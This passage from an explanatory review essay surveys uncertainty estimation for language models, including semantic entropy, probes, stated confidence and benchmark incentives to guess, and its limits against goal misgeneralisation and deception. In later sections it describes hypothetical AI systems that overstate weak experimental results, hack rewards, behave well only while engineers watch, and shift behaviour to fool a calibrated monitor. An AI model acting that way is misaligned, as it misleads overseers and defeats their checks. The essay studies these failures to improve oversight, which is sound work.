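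Farquhar and colleagues conclude that confabulations are one of the main types of error. That is plausible for these tests, but the researchers removed the passages partly to provoke confabulation. A model that can consult a document or search engine may make a different mix of errors.

They present the work as progress on "a portion of the problem" of scalable oversight, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". This is fair, because a person who can't tell whether an answer about a protein is right gets some help from knowing that the model gives a different answer each time. This safety claim is also narrower and better supported than the 2017 claims about averted car crashes.

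### Uncertainty from a single answer

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as producing one, which is hard to justify for every question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the entropy from fewer samples. Its method needs 41% fewer on average for the same performance, or about six answers instead of ten.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the extra samples. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The Oxford researchers sampled ten answers from a model to each of a set of questions, calculated the semantic entropy for each question, and labelled it high or low. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to predict the label. After training, the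 probe needs only one answer. The method does not require the correct answers, because the probe learns to predict the entropy, not whether the model is right.

The probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and task. They worked almost as well on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. A system could therefore decline a question without using any computation to generate an answer.

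On one dataset, a probe could apparently do well just by recognising yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings. To check that the probes weren't relying on superficial features of the questions, Kossen and colleagues gave one model passages containing the answers. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had not been trained on questions with passages.

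The obvious alternative for detecting errors is a probe trained directly on whether answers are right. Such probes and the entropy probes did about equally well on the tasks they were trained on. On new tasks, the entropy probes had an AUROC 8 to 11 points higher (on a scale of 0 to 100) for short answers from three small models. The advantage was 2 and 6 points for longer answers from two larger models. The entropy probes still performed worse than semantic entropy itself.

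Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to find inside the model than truth is, because uncertainty is a property of the model while truth depends on the outside world. This would explain the better results on new tasks, but it also implies that a probe trained to predict semantic entropy should not be expected to detect errors the model makes consistently. A probe trained on right and wrong answers could learn to detect some of those errors, if its training set includes them and what it learns generalises.

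### Questions for obstetricians

In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, including Kossen, Li and Gal, tested semantic entropy on questions from the examinations that doctors take for membership of Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. They took 1,644 questions from a private database, so OpenAI's GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen them in training. They turned the multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones and sampled ten answers to each question from the model.

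The model got half of the questions right: 58% in the first part of the examination, which mostly tests knowledge, and 43% in the second, which mostly tests clinical reasoning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's wording was under its own probabilities. Semantic entropy was about equally useful on both parts. The discrete version, which does not need the model's probabilities, did almost as well as the full one.

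Three specialists then checked 105 of the questions by hand. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose to 0.97 when measured against their judgements. When all ten answers fell into one group, they judged its meaning correct in 90% of cases, but when there were two groups, they judged the larger one correct in only 11%.

These figures need caution. The specialists found the grouping fully correct for only 30% of the questions, by a strict standard that required every group to have a single meaning and no two groups to share one. Where all ten answers formed one group, the specialists accepted the group's meaning in 90% of cases but accepted the lowest-perplexity answer, which belonged to that group, in only 57%. This gap is unexplained, but either some groups mixed different meanings or the two judgements used different standards. The 0.76 from the full set is a safer guide than the 0.97 from the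 small one.

Even by the favourable figure, about one in ten unanimous answers is wrong. The estimate is rough, since the percentages imply two errors among 21 questions. These are the errors that matter most in a clinic, because a doctor who takes agreement as a sign that an answer needs no checking would pass them on to patients.

### Confidence in words

A simpler approach is to ask a model how sure it is. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans, from Oxford and OpenAI, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer, such as "61%". They chose arithmetic questions because GPT-3's arithmetic abilities differed so much from a person's that it could not give accurate confidence levels by copying how people express doubt.

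Their training method was crude but effective. They divided the problems into narrow types, such as adding numbers with a certain number of digits, and measured how often GPT-3 answered each type correctly. They then trained it to state that percentage as its confidence for every problem of that type. An easy problem of a difficult type, such as 10 × 10 among the two-digit multiplications, would therefore get too low a confidence.

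They trained the model on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems and tested it on two other sets, one of questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and one of multiplication and division problems. The table gives the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) and the average calibration gap across bins of answers. Both are percentages, and lower is better.

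| Source of the confidence | Several right answers: squared gap | Several right answers: calibration gap | Multiplication and division: squared gap | Multiplication and division: calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Trained probability of "true" | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| One fixed figure for every question | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

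Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence generalised reasonably well to both sets. The table supports this for the first set, where GPT-3's answers were right much more often than in training and every other method was badly underconfident. But its squared gap there was 22.0, only a little better than the 25.0 it would have scored by always saying "50%". On multiplication and division, stated confidence had the worst calibration of the four methods.

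They wanted models to state their confidence for alignment reasons. They called a model honest if it could communicate everything it represented internally and did not misrepresent it. An honest model with a harmful internal state could reveal that state to people, who could then act. They acknowledged that good calibration does not prove honesty, since a model might imitate a well-calibrated person, but they thought this unlikely for a model that was well calibrated on many different kinds of question.

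By 2026, the confidence that language models state is informative but still tends to be too high. *DirEAG* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on human feedback can be better calibrated in words than in their token probabilities, but that they are still often overconfident. Stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked for it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) attributes the overconfidence to training text, from which a model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. The paper also reports that stated confidence becomes less reliable under distribution shift, a weakness that Ovadia and colleagues found in image classifiers in 2019.

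Further training can make a model's stated confidence more reliable. In one experiment in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state calibrated confidence reduced the logarithmic penalty on its confidence figures from 4.99 to 0.50 without making its answers worse. Stating 50% every time would give a penalty of 0.69. The model did much worse than that before the training, probably because it was nearly certain of many wrong answers. These results don't establish how well calibrated the strongest models of late 2026 are, because much of the evidence comes from older or smaller models.

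### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that confident errors are an ordinary result of how companies train and test language models. They address each stage of training separately.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. To show why this produces errors even if the text contains none, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can take it, by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}}$ is the share it misjudges, the share of errors in the text it writes is at least

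$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is tiny. A model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore get roughly 20% wrong when it generates them.

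Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has not seen. Researchers can estimate the share of such unseen facts using Alan Turing's idea that the proportion of things seen exactly once in a sample is close to the probability that the next thing will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

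Hallucination is still not inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise responds "I don't know" never hallucinates. The second stage, post-training, could in principle teach a language model to do the same. But a graph that OpenAI published in 2023 shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

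Kalai and colleagues blame how benchmarks are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may score it below a fluent wrong answer. Under such rules, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, and a company that chooses models by these scores will choose the one that guesses.

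They propose that a test should state a confidence threshold $t$ in its instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $q$ then expects to score

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. The table shows the expected score for answering; "I don't know" always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Threshold 50% (penalty 1) | Threshold 75% (penalty 3) | Threshold 90% (penalty 9) |
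|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should announce the penalty and that the main benchmarks should adopt such penalties. They think separate tests for hallucination have little effect while the scores that companies advertise still reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues repeated the case in *Nature* in May 2026, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, where they call tests with announced penalties "open rubric" evaluations.

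The arithmetic behind this incentive is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the overconfidence the incentive explains, because that depends on how closely companies train their models towards these benchmarks. The reward models used in post-training may matter as much. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that when reward models give higher scores to confident and detailed answers, training shifts the language model towards detailed fabrication. In either case, the overconfidence comes from the training objective, so a better estimate of uncertainty would not remove it. A model could have an accurate internal estimate that it is 30% likely to be right and still answer without hesitation, because its training has rewarded that.

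### Ignorance or variety

Semantic entropy is hard to classify as either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues decline to separate the two, but say that the errors they detect come from a lack of knowledge, which sounds epistemic. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes semantic entropy as aleatoric. This is correct by the standard formula, because semantic entropy is calculated from the output of one model with fixed weights, while the epistemic term measures disagreement between models with different weights.

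The confusion supports the complaint in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that two words are used for many different concepts. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from a decision instead. As *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) summarises their approach, predictive uncertainty is the loss a system expects, given its own beliefs, if it acts as well as it can. Epistemic uncertainty is how much the system expects further data to reduce that loss, so it depends on what data the system plans to collect.

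Three requests to a language model show the difference. Suppose that an unacceptable answer costs 1 and an acceptable one costs nothing.

| Request | Semantic entropy | Expected loss now | Expected loss after a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a city in France | High | 0 | 0 |
| Give a stranger's birthday | High | Nearly 1 | 0 |
| Predict tomorrow's coin toss | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Semantic entropy is high both for the French cities, because there are many good answers, and for the birthday, because the model lacks the information. The expected loss distinguishes the two cases and shows that a search is worthwhile only for the birthday.

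These are still the system's own beliefs. If a model assigns near-certain probability to the wrong birthday, its expected loss is close to zero, which gives it no reason to search. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* tries to address this with a bias term that compares the model with the outside world. Calculating that term requires some knowledge of the truth, which a user with a hard question lacks.

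### Long answers and agents

Most of these experiments used answers of a sentence or less. A paragraph makes many claims, and two paragraphs about the same person seldom entail each other, even if both are accurate. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assessed each claim in a paragraph separately. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people who were just well known enough to have a Wikipedia page. A program split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, the program wrote six questions that the claim might answer, obtained three new answers to each question, and averaged the semantic entropy over the questions.

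This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but P(True) did slightly better if a system discarded more than about a fifth of the claims. The main source of error was questions that sometimes missed the point of the claim. The method also requires a lot of computation. A biography of about 440 characters contains seven claims on average, so checking it takes nearly 130 extra answers. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a check that requires less computation, which looks for words in an answer that are rare in other answers to the same question, but word counts capture meaning poorly.

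GPT-4 often replied that the information was not available, and ten such replies would have counted as perfect agreement. The researchers therefore set the uncertainty to its maximum when more than half the answers to a question were refusals.

Agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs, searching and acting on the results, make all of this harder. An agent that takes 50 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, completes them all without an error only 61% of the time. A wrong step also changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one, so repeated runs diverge for reasons unrelated to ignorance. Two programs can look quite different and both work, as with the French cities. Some benchmarks for agents also reward guessing. SWE-bench, one of the nine that Kalai and colleagues list, requires a software repair and gives no credit to a system that reports it could not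 find one.

Suppose a company asks an agent to invent a better way of training models. The agent runs many experiments, finds only a small improvement, and reports it as a large one.

Semantic entropy would be hard to use on such a write-up. Running the whole project ten times would cost ten times as much, and the ten reports would describe different experiments. Checking one report claim by claim, as with the biographies, would be more practical. But the agent ran the experiments itself and has the results, so lack of information does not obviously explain the overstatement. If training has taught a model to describe weak results as strong ones, it will probably do so every time, and ten samples of the same claim will agree.

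## Which alignment failures uncertainty estimates can reveal

An uncertainty estimate can warn of a failure only if the system is unsure about something relevant to that failure. The office-cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could be unsure about facts, such as whether an object on the floor is a bag. It could also be unsure about its task, such as whether people want bags cleared away. The table lists what a perfect estimate of each kind of uncertainty would show for four ways the robot could go wrong.

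| Failure | What the robot does | Uncertainty about the facts | Uncertainty about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Takes a bag for rubbish in poor light | High | Low |
| Reward hacking | Closes its eyes so that it sees no mess | Low | High, if it treats its reward as only a clue to what people want |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Recognises a bag and throws it away | Low | High, if its training never showed what to do with bags |
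| Deception | Spares bags only while engineers are checking | Low | Low |

Most of the British methods estimate uncertainty about facts. Ensembles of reward models capture some of the uncertainty about the task, but they miss any reward hacking that every model in the ensemble scores highly.

### Mistakes and misalignment

In Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues call a harm misalignment if the reason for it lies in the system or its training, even if the system could not put that reason into words. One of their examples is a loan system that rejects more applicants from minority groups because part of it responds to their minority status. They call a harm a mistake if the reason lies in surroundings that the system had no information about, for example when it tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral.

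Most of the British work dealt with mistakes. A network that labels a cat as a terrier has too little information about cats, so a perfect estimate of its uncertainty would be high.

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because it covers only severe harm, meaning harm to humanity as a whole. They say a self-driving car crash does not qualify, since human drivers have fatal crashes all the time. The plan therefore excludes the accident that Gal used to argue for uncertainty estimates. They also argue that a few unintended actions can seldom cause a catastrophe, and that defences against deliberate attacks should stop accidents too.

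Shah and colleagues think severe harm from mistakes is most plausible in military uses and in research. For example, an AI system might develop "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, without understanding the danger. A warning would be extremely valuable, but an uncertainty estimate can only compare the hypotheses a system has. If none of them includes the danger, the system may be confident that the research is safe. Shah and colleagues give mistakes low priority based on judgement, not estimated probabilities. That priority seems reasonable for catastrophes, but it does not justify neglecting mistakes that harm individual patients.

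### An agent that ran past the coin

Shah and colleagues count goal misgeneralisation as misalignment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave a well-known demonstration of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Two of them, Lauro Langosco and David Krueger, were at Cambridge.

The researchers used a video game called CoinRun, in which an agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to run right, which had always earned the same reward as going for the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common.

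In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the experiment. Zac Kenton, formerly of Gal's group, co-wrote the paper. The original agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it was probably collecting coins only by bumping into them. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

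The agent had an actor, which chose its actions, and a critic, which predicted how much reward would follow. Langosco and colleagues also found that the critic predicted high rewards near the end wall, and that across 950 images from different stages of the game, the coin's presence made no discernible difference to its predictions. An uncertainty estimate based on the critic would probably not have responded to a misplaced coin either.

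The actor and the critic had even learned different wrong goals. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's prediction was highest just before it. Comparing the two would have revealed that they disagreed about the wall, but not that both were ignoring the coin.

### Certain of its actions, with its goal left open

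Shah, Varma and colleagues show how an agent can be certain what to do when its training data have not settled its goal. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, from her past choices. It gives each flight a score,

$$\theta_{\text{cost}} \times \text{cost} + \theta_{\text{stops}} \times \text{stops} + \theta_{\text{night}} \times \text{night}$$

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and it books the flight with the highest score. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, because she dislikes expense, stops and night flights. The assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2. The first three rows below come from the example, and the last two are an invented choice that it might meet later.

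| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Alice's real score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice chose this | 7 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| Alice rejected this | 4 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1 |
| Alice rejected this | 8 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 3 |
| New day flight | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| New night flight | 9 | 0 | 1 | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights explain Alice's past choice, but they lead to different flights in the new case. The assistant has only one set, so its choice has an entropy of zero. If it considered both sets equally likely, its choice would have an entropy of 1 bit, all of it mutual information, and it could ask Alice. If its prior favoured the wrong weights by 99 to 1, the entropy would be only 0.08 bits. More bookings like the old ones would not change those odds, because both sets of weights predict them equally well.

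The CoinRun agent's action probabilities have the same limitation. They show the agent's confidence that jumping will help it run right, but not whether its designers wanted it to run right.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof about two goals that are served by the same behaviour in every training situation but conflict sharply in some other one. If training can produce any capable agent that does well in the training situations, it can produce one that pursues the wrong goal. The agent in the proof has a correct model of its world, so even a perfect estimate of its uncertainty about the facts would not reveal the wrong goal. The proof shows only that this can happen. How often it does depends on which goals training tends to favour.

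A language model can even misgeneralise by asking for help. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, ten examples in which the computer asked for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an arithmetic expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?". It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question first. Gopher already had all the information it needed, so the question was not a sign of uncertainty.

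If an agent behaved erratically in unfamiliar conditions, that would at least be a warning. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) at Cambridge trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents again with another object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

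Training had not required consistent choices between such pairs. Yet when Brown and Young used three-quarters of an agent's pairs to give each object a score, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 90% of the remaining pairs. This measures consistency rather than confidence, because an agent that prefers one object only 55% of the time can still be consistent. But it suggests that agents often follow orderly preferences in new conditions. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the order of training. Using that order may be a more direct way to anticipate a wrong goal than measuring the agent's uncertainty.

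### An agent that could ask for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent's uncertainty could signal when it needed help in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level, and a second, the expert, with coins in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins and asked the expert to choose its next action whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold based on the training levels. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty, including the entropy of the action probabilities and the probability of the most likely action.

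Asking for help always improved the results, and all five measures did about equally well. But the agent rarely asked when it reached the misplaced coin. It asked most often at the far wall, after it had run past the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of the five measures, probably because some requests came early enough for the expert to steer the agent to the coin.

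Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, which flags observations unlike those in training. It worked better on the agent's internal features than on the raw images, but even then it did only about as well as asking for help at random. The timing of the requests was also unrelated to when the coin appeared.

To find out whether a better signal existed, they trained two more systems on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. A real designer could not normally train on those levels. Both systems far outperformed every other method. The system that used the game's images called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The system that used the original agent's features called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lay.

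Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's features did not represent the coin. During training, the agent could earn its reward without recognising coins, just as the classifier that Li and colleagues studied did not need to recognise dogs. An uncertainty estimate based on those features cannot respond to a coin, however well it is calculated. A Bayesian treatment of the whole network might include weight settings that do represent coins, but this experiment tested only the uncertainty of a single trained agent. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for the wider problem, in which an agent must decide in new conditions when to hand control to an expert it could not practise with during training.

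This also makes it harder to separate mistakes from misalignment. The CoinRun agent is misaligned by Google DeepMind's definition, because its failure comes from its training. But it does not know, in the ordinary sense of the word, that it is passing a coin.

### Hypotheses that disagree about the goal

A natural reply is to have the system keep many hypotheses about its goal and ask a person whenever the hypotheses disagree. Shah, Varma and colleagues suggest this, and name Bayesian neural networks and ensembles as ways to do it. They see two difficulties besides the computation required. A system that acts only when all its hypotheses agree may ask too often, while one that averages its hypotheses depends heavily on the prior, as in the flight example.

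The hypotheses also have to differ. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour from several random starts, so an ordinary deep ensemble of CoinRun agents would probably agree on running right. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, attribute such agreement to training's bias towards simple solutions. They cite a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain rather than the collapsed lung. If every member of an ensemble learns this shortcut, the ensemble may confidently miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient.

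Lee and colleagues therefore train the hypotheses to differ. Their network has several final parts, called heads, which must all label the training data correctly. They also train the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled examples from the new setting. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because one head could reverse another's answers while relying on the same feature. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, one head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background. A person can then choose between them by labelling a picture of a cow in a desert. In tests where a misleading feature matched the label perfectly during training, choosing a head with four such labels worked better than either of two standard retraining methods with 128.

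Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method with uncertainty estimates as one of its aims. They train one model normally, then train a second to fit the same data while penalising agreement with the first on unfamiliar inputs. With two classes, the penalty on an input is

$$-\log\left(p_1 (1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\, p_2\right)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the first class. If both are 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives 0.1 instead, it falls to 0.20. The average prediction is then 0.5, so the pair reports high uncertainty although each model is confident.

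These methods are limited as a safeguard because they need examples of the new conditions. Shah, Varma and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learns, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book restaurants when Alice wants to see friends. Once the pandemic starts, it keeps booking restaurants, even though she would prefer video calls. In 2019 nobody could have given it real examples of social life in lockdown. Making hypotheses disagree is difficult for much the same reason as describing out-of-distribution data in advance.

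*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to the coin problem. The algorithm explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving rewards, and produced two hypotheses about what had earned the reward in training: reaching the right-hand end or reaching the coin. A cautious version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at an image representing each hypothesis and chose the right one. The table shows how often each agent reached the coin in 50,000 new levels.

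| Agent | Reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of two hypotheses | 65.4% |
| Pursues the hypothesis a person chose | 71.7% |

This is useful evidence for the reply, because a single answer from a person helped more than averaging the hypotheses. But the company Aligned AI was testing its own proprietary algorithm in a game with only two obvious goals, and the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues also did not test whether disagreement among the hypotheses could warn of a problem while the agent was playing.

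Changing how an agent is trained may work better than measuring disagreement. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses small grid worlds to compare ordinary training with methods that aim to minimise worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned. The regret-based methods were more robust to goal misgeneralisation, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

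### Why a deceptive model need not be uncertain

To illustrate deception, Shah, Varma and colleagues compare two very capable systems. One does its task as its designers intended. The other has a different goal, but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. Both behave identically in training, so the designers cannot tell from the training data which one they have. When the deceptive system gives a false answer, it can be certain about the facts, what people want, and the answer it will give.

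Suppose a model answers that a bridge is safe but internally assigns only a 1% probability to the bridge being safe. The entropy is 0.08 bits. An honest model that gives the same answer and assigns it a 99% probability also has an entropy of 0.08 bits, because entropy does not depend on which answer the probabilities favour. Even a perfect measurement of uncertainty would not distinguish the two models. Sampling more answers wouldn't help either, since semantic entropy is zero when a model repeats the same lie.

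An overseer would need to know what the model believes as well as how strongly it believes it. In the 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues call their approach informed oversight. If people knew everything the system knew when it produced an answer, and still correctly endorsed the answer, they could rule out misalignment. Interpretability might provide some of that knowledge, but Shah and colleagues describe it as too immature to check whether a system is only pretending to be aligned.

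Better calibration could help a deceptive model. Suppose the model gains 10 by pursuing its own goal unnoticed and loses 100 if someone catches it. Acting is worthwhile only if its chance of going unnoticed is above about 91%. A well-calibrated model would be less likely to overestimate that chance and give itself away.

The uncertainty that matters here is that of the people overseeing the system, who should keep both hypotheses in mind. Measuring the deceptive model's own uncertainty doesn't apply this principle, but the imitator and guardrail that Cohen and Bengio helped to design do, by keeping every sufficiently plausible hypothesis.

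A second problem arises when another AI system does the monitoring. Most methods assume that the data distribution stays the same, but Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned system may understand that it is being judged and change its behaviour. They compare monitoring such a system to defending computers against human attackers.

Suppose a monitor examines 10,000 outputs. It gives 9,000 of them a 1% risk of being harmful, and 90 of those are harmful. The other 1,000 get a 50% risk, and 500 are harmful. The monitor is perfectly calibrated, and people review the 1,000 risky outputs. Then the system changes, and those 500 harmful outputs get a 1% risk score too. The low-risk group now contains 590 harmful outputs out of 9,500, or 6.2%. The change has made the monitor's scores much less accurate, but they show less uncertainty. New calibration data would correct the 1% estimate only until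 the system changed again.

### A judge that knows when to ask

The strongest case for uncertainty estimates in alignment relies on a separate system reporting its own uncertainty accurately, rather than on a deceptive system revealing its doubts. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt list calibration and anomaly detection among the open problems. Carlini had helped defeat ten detectors of adversarial images, so he knew how far existing methods fell short.

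In Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues propose using cheaper AI judges to examine a powerful system's outputs during training and use, because people cannot carefully check everything it does. These judges will often be less capable than the system they oversee, so they need to recognise cases they cannot assess and pass them to a more expensive judge or a person. Shah and colleagues write that training and monitoring "may even require" models that maintain uncertainty. During training, uncertainty estimates would help find the situations in which the system most needs correction.

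A simple calculation shows why the judge's calibration matters. If it gives an action a probability $p$ of being harmful, the harm would cost $L$, and a review costs $c$, the action is worth reviewing when

$$pL > c$$

If a harmful action causes a loss of 1,000 and a review causes a loss of 1, the judge should refer any action with a risk of harm above 0.1% for review. An overconfident judge might assign a risk of 0.01% to each action in a group where 1% are harmful. It would refer none of them, although the expected loss from each is 10.

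This is Gal's 2016 proposal to pass uncertain inputs to a person or a slower model, with a judge in place of the image classifier. The British influence is fairly direct. Farquhar and Kenton co-wrote the plan, which cites Monte Carlo dropout, semantic entropy and the probes that Kossen and colleagues trained. Whether an output is harmful is a question of fact, and the judge can be uncertain about it even if the system that produced the output is not. Its uncertainty estimates can therefore help against misalignment as well as mistakes, provided the judge itself is not misaligned.

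In the plan, Shah and colleagues are less enthusiastic about the methods. They say that Bayesian neural networks, dropout and ensembles are often hard to scale to large language models. They see more promise in training a model to state its confidence, checking whether its answers agree in meaning, and probing its internal features. Training a judge directly on the right distribution of cases, with an ordinary loss such as $-\log p$, should make it calibrated on that distribution, but a judge adapted from a general language model isn't guaranteed to be.

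They also expect judges to face questions that people are very unsure about. They measure calibration against the most reliable oversight available, so a judge can be well calibrated by accurately predicting what the best overseer would decide. If that overseer cannot tell whether a complicated plan is safe, even a perfectly calibrated judge may approve a dangerous one.
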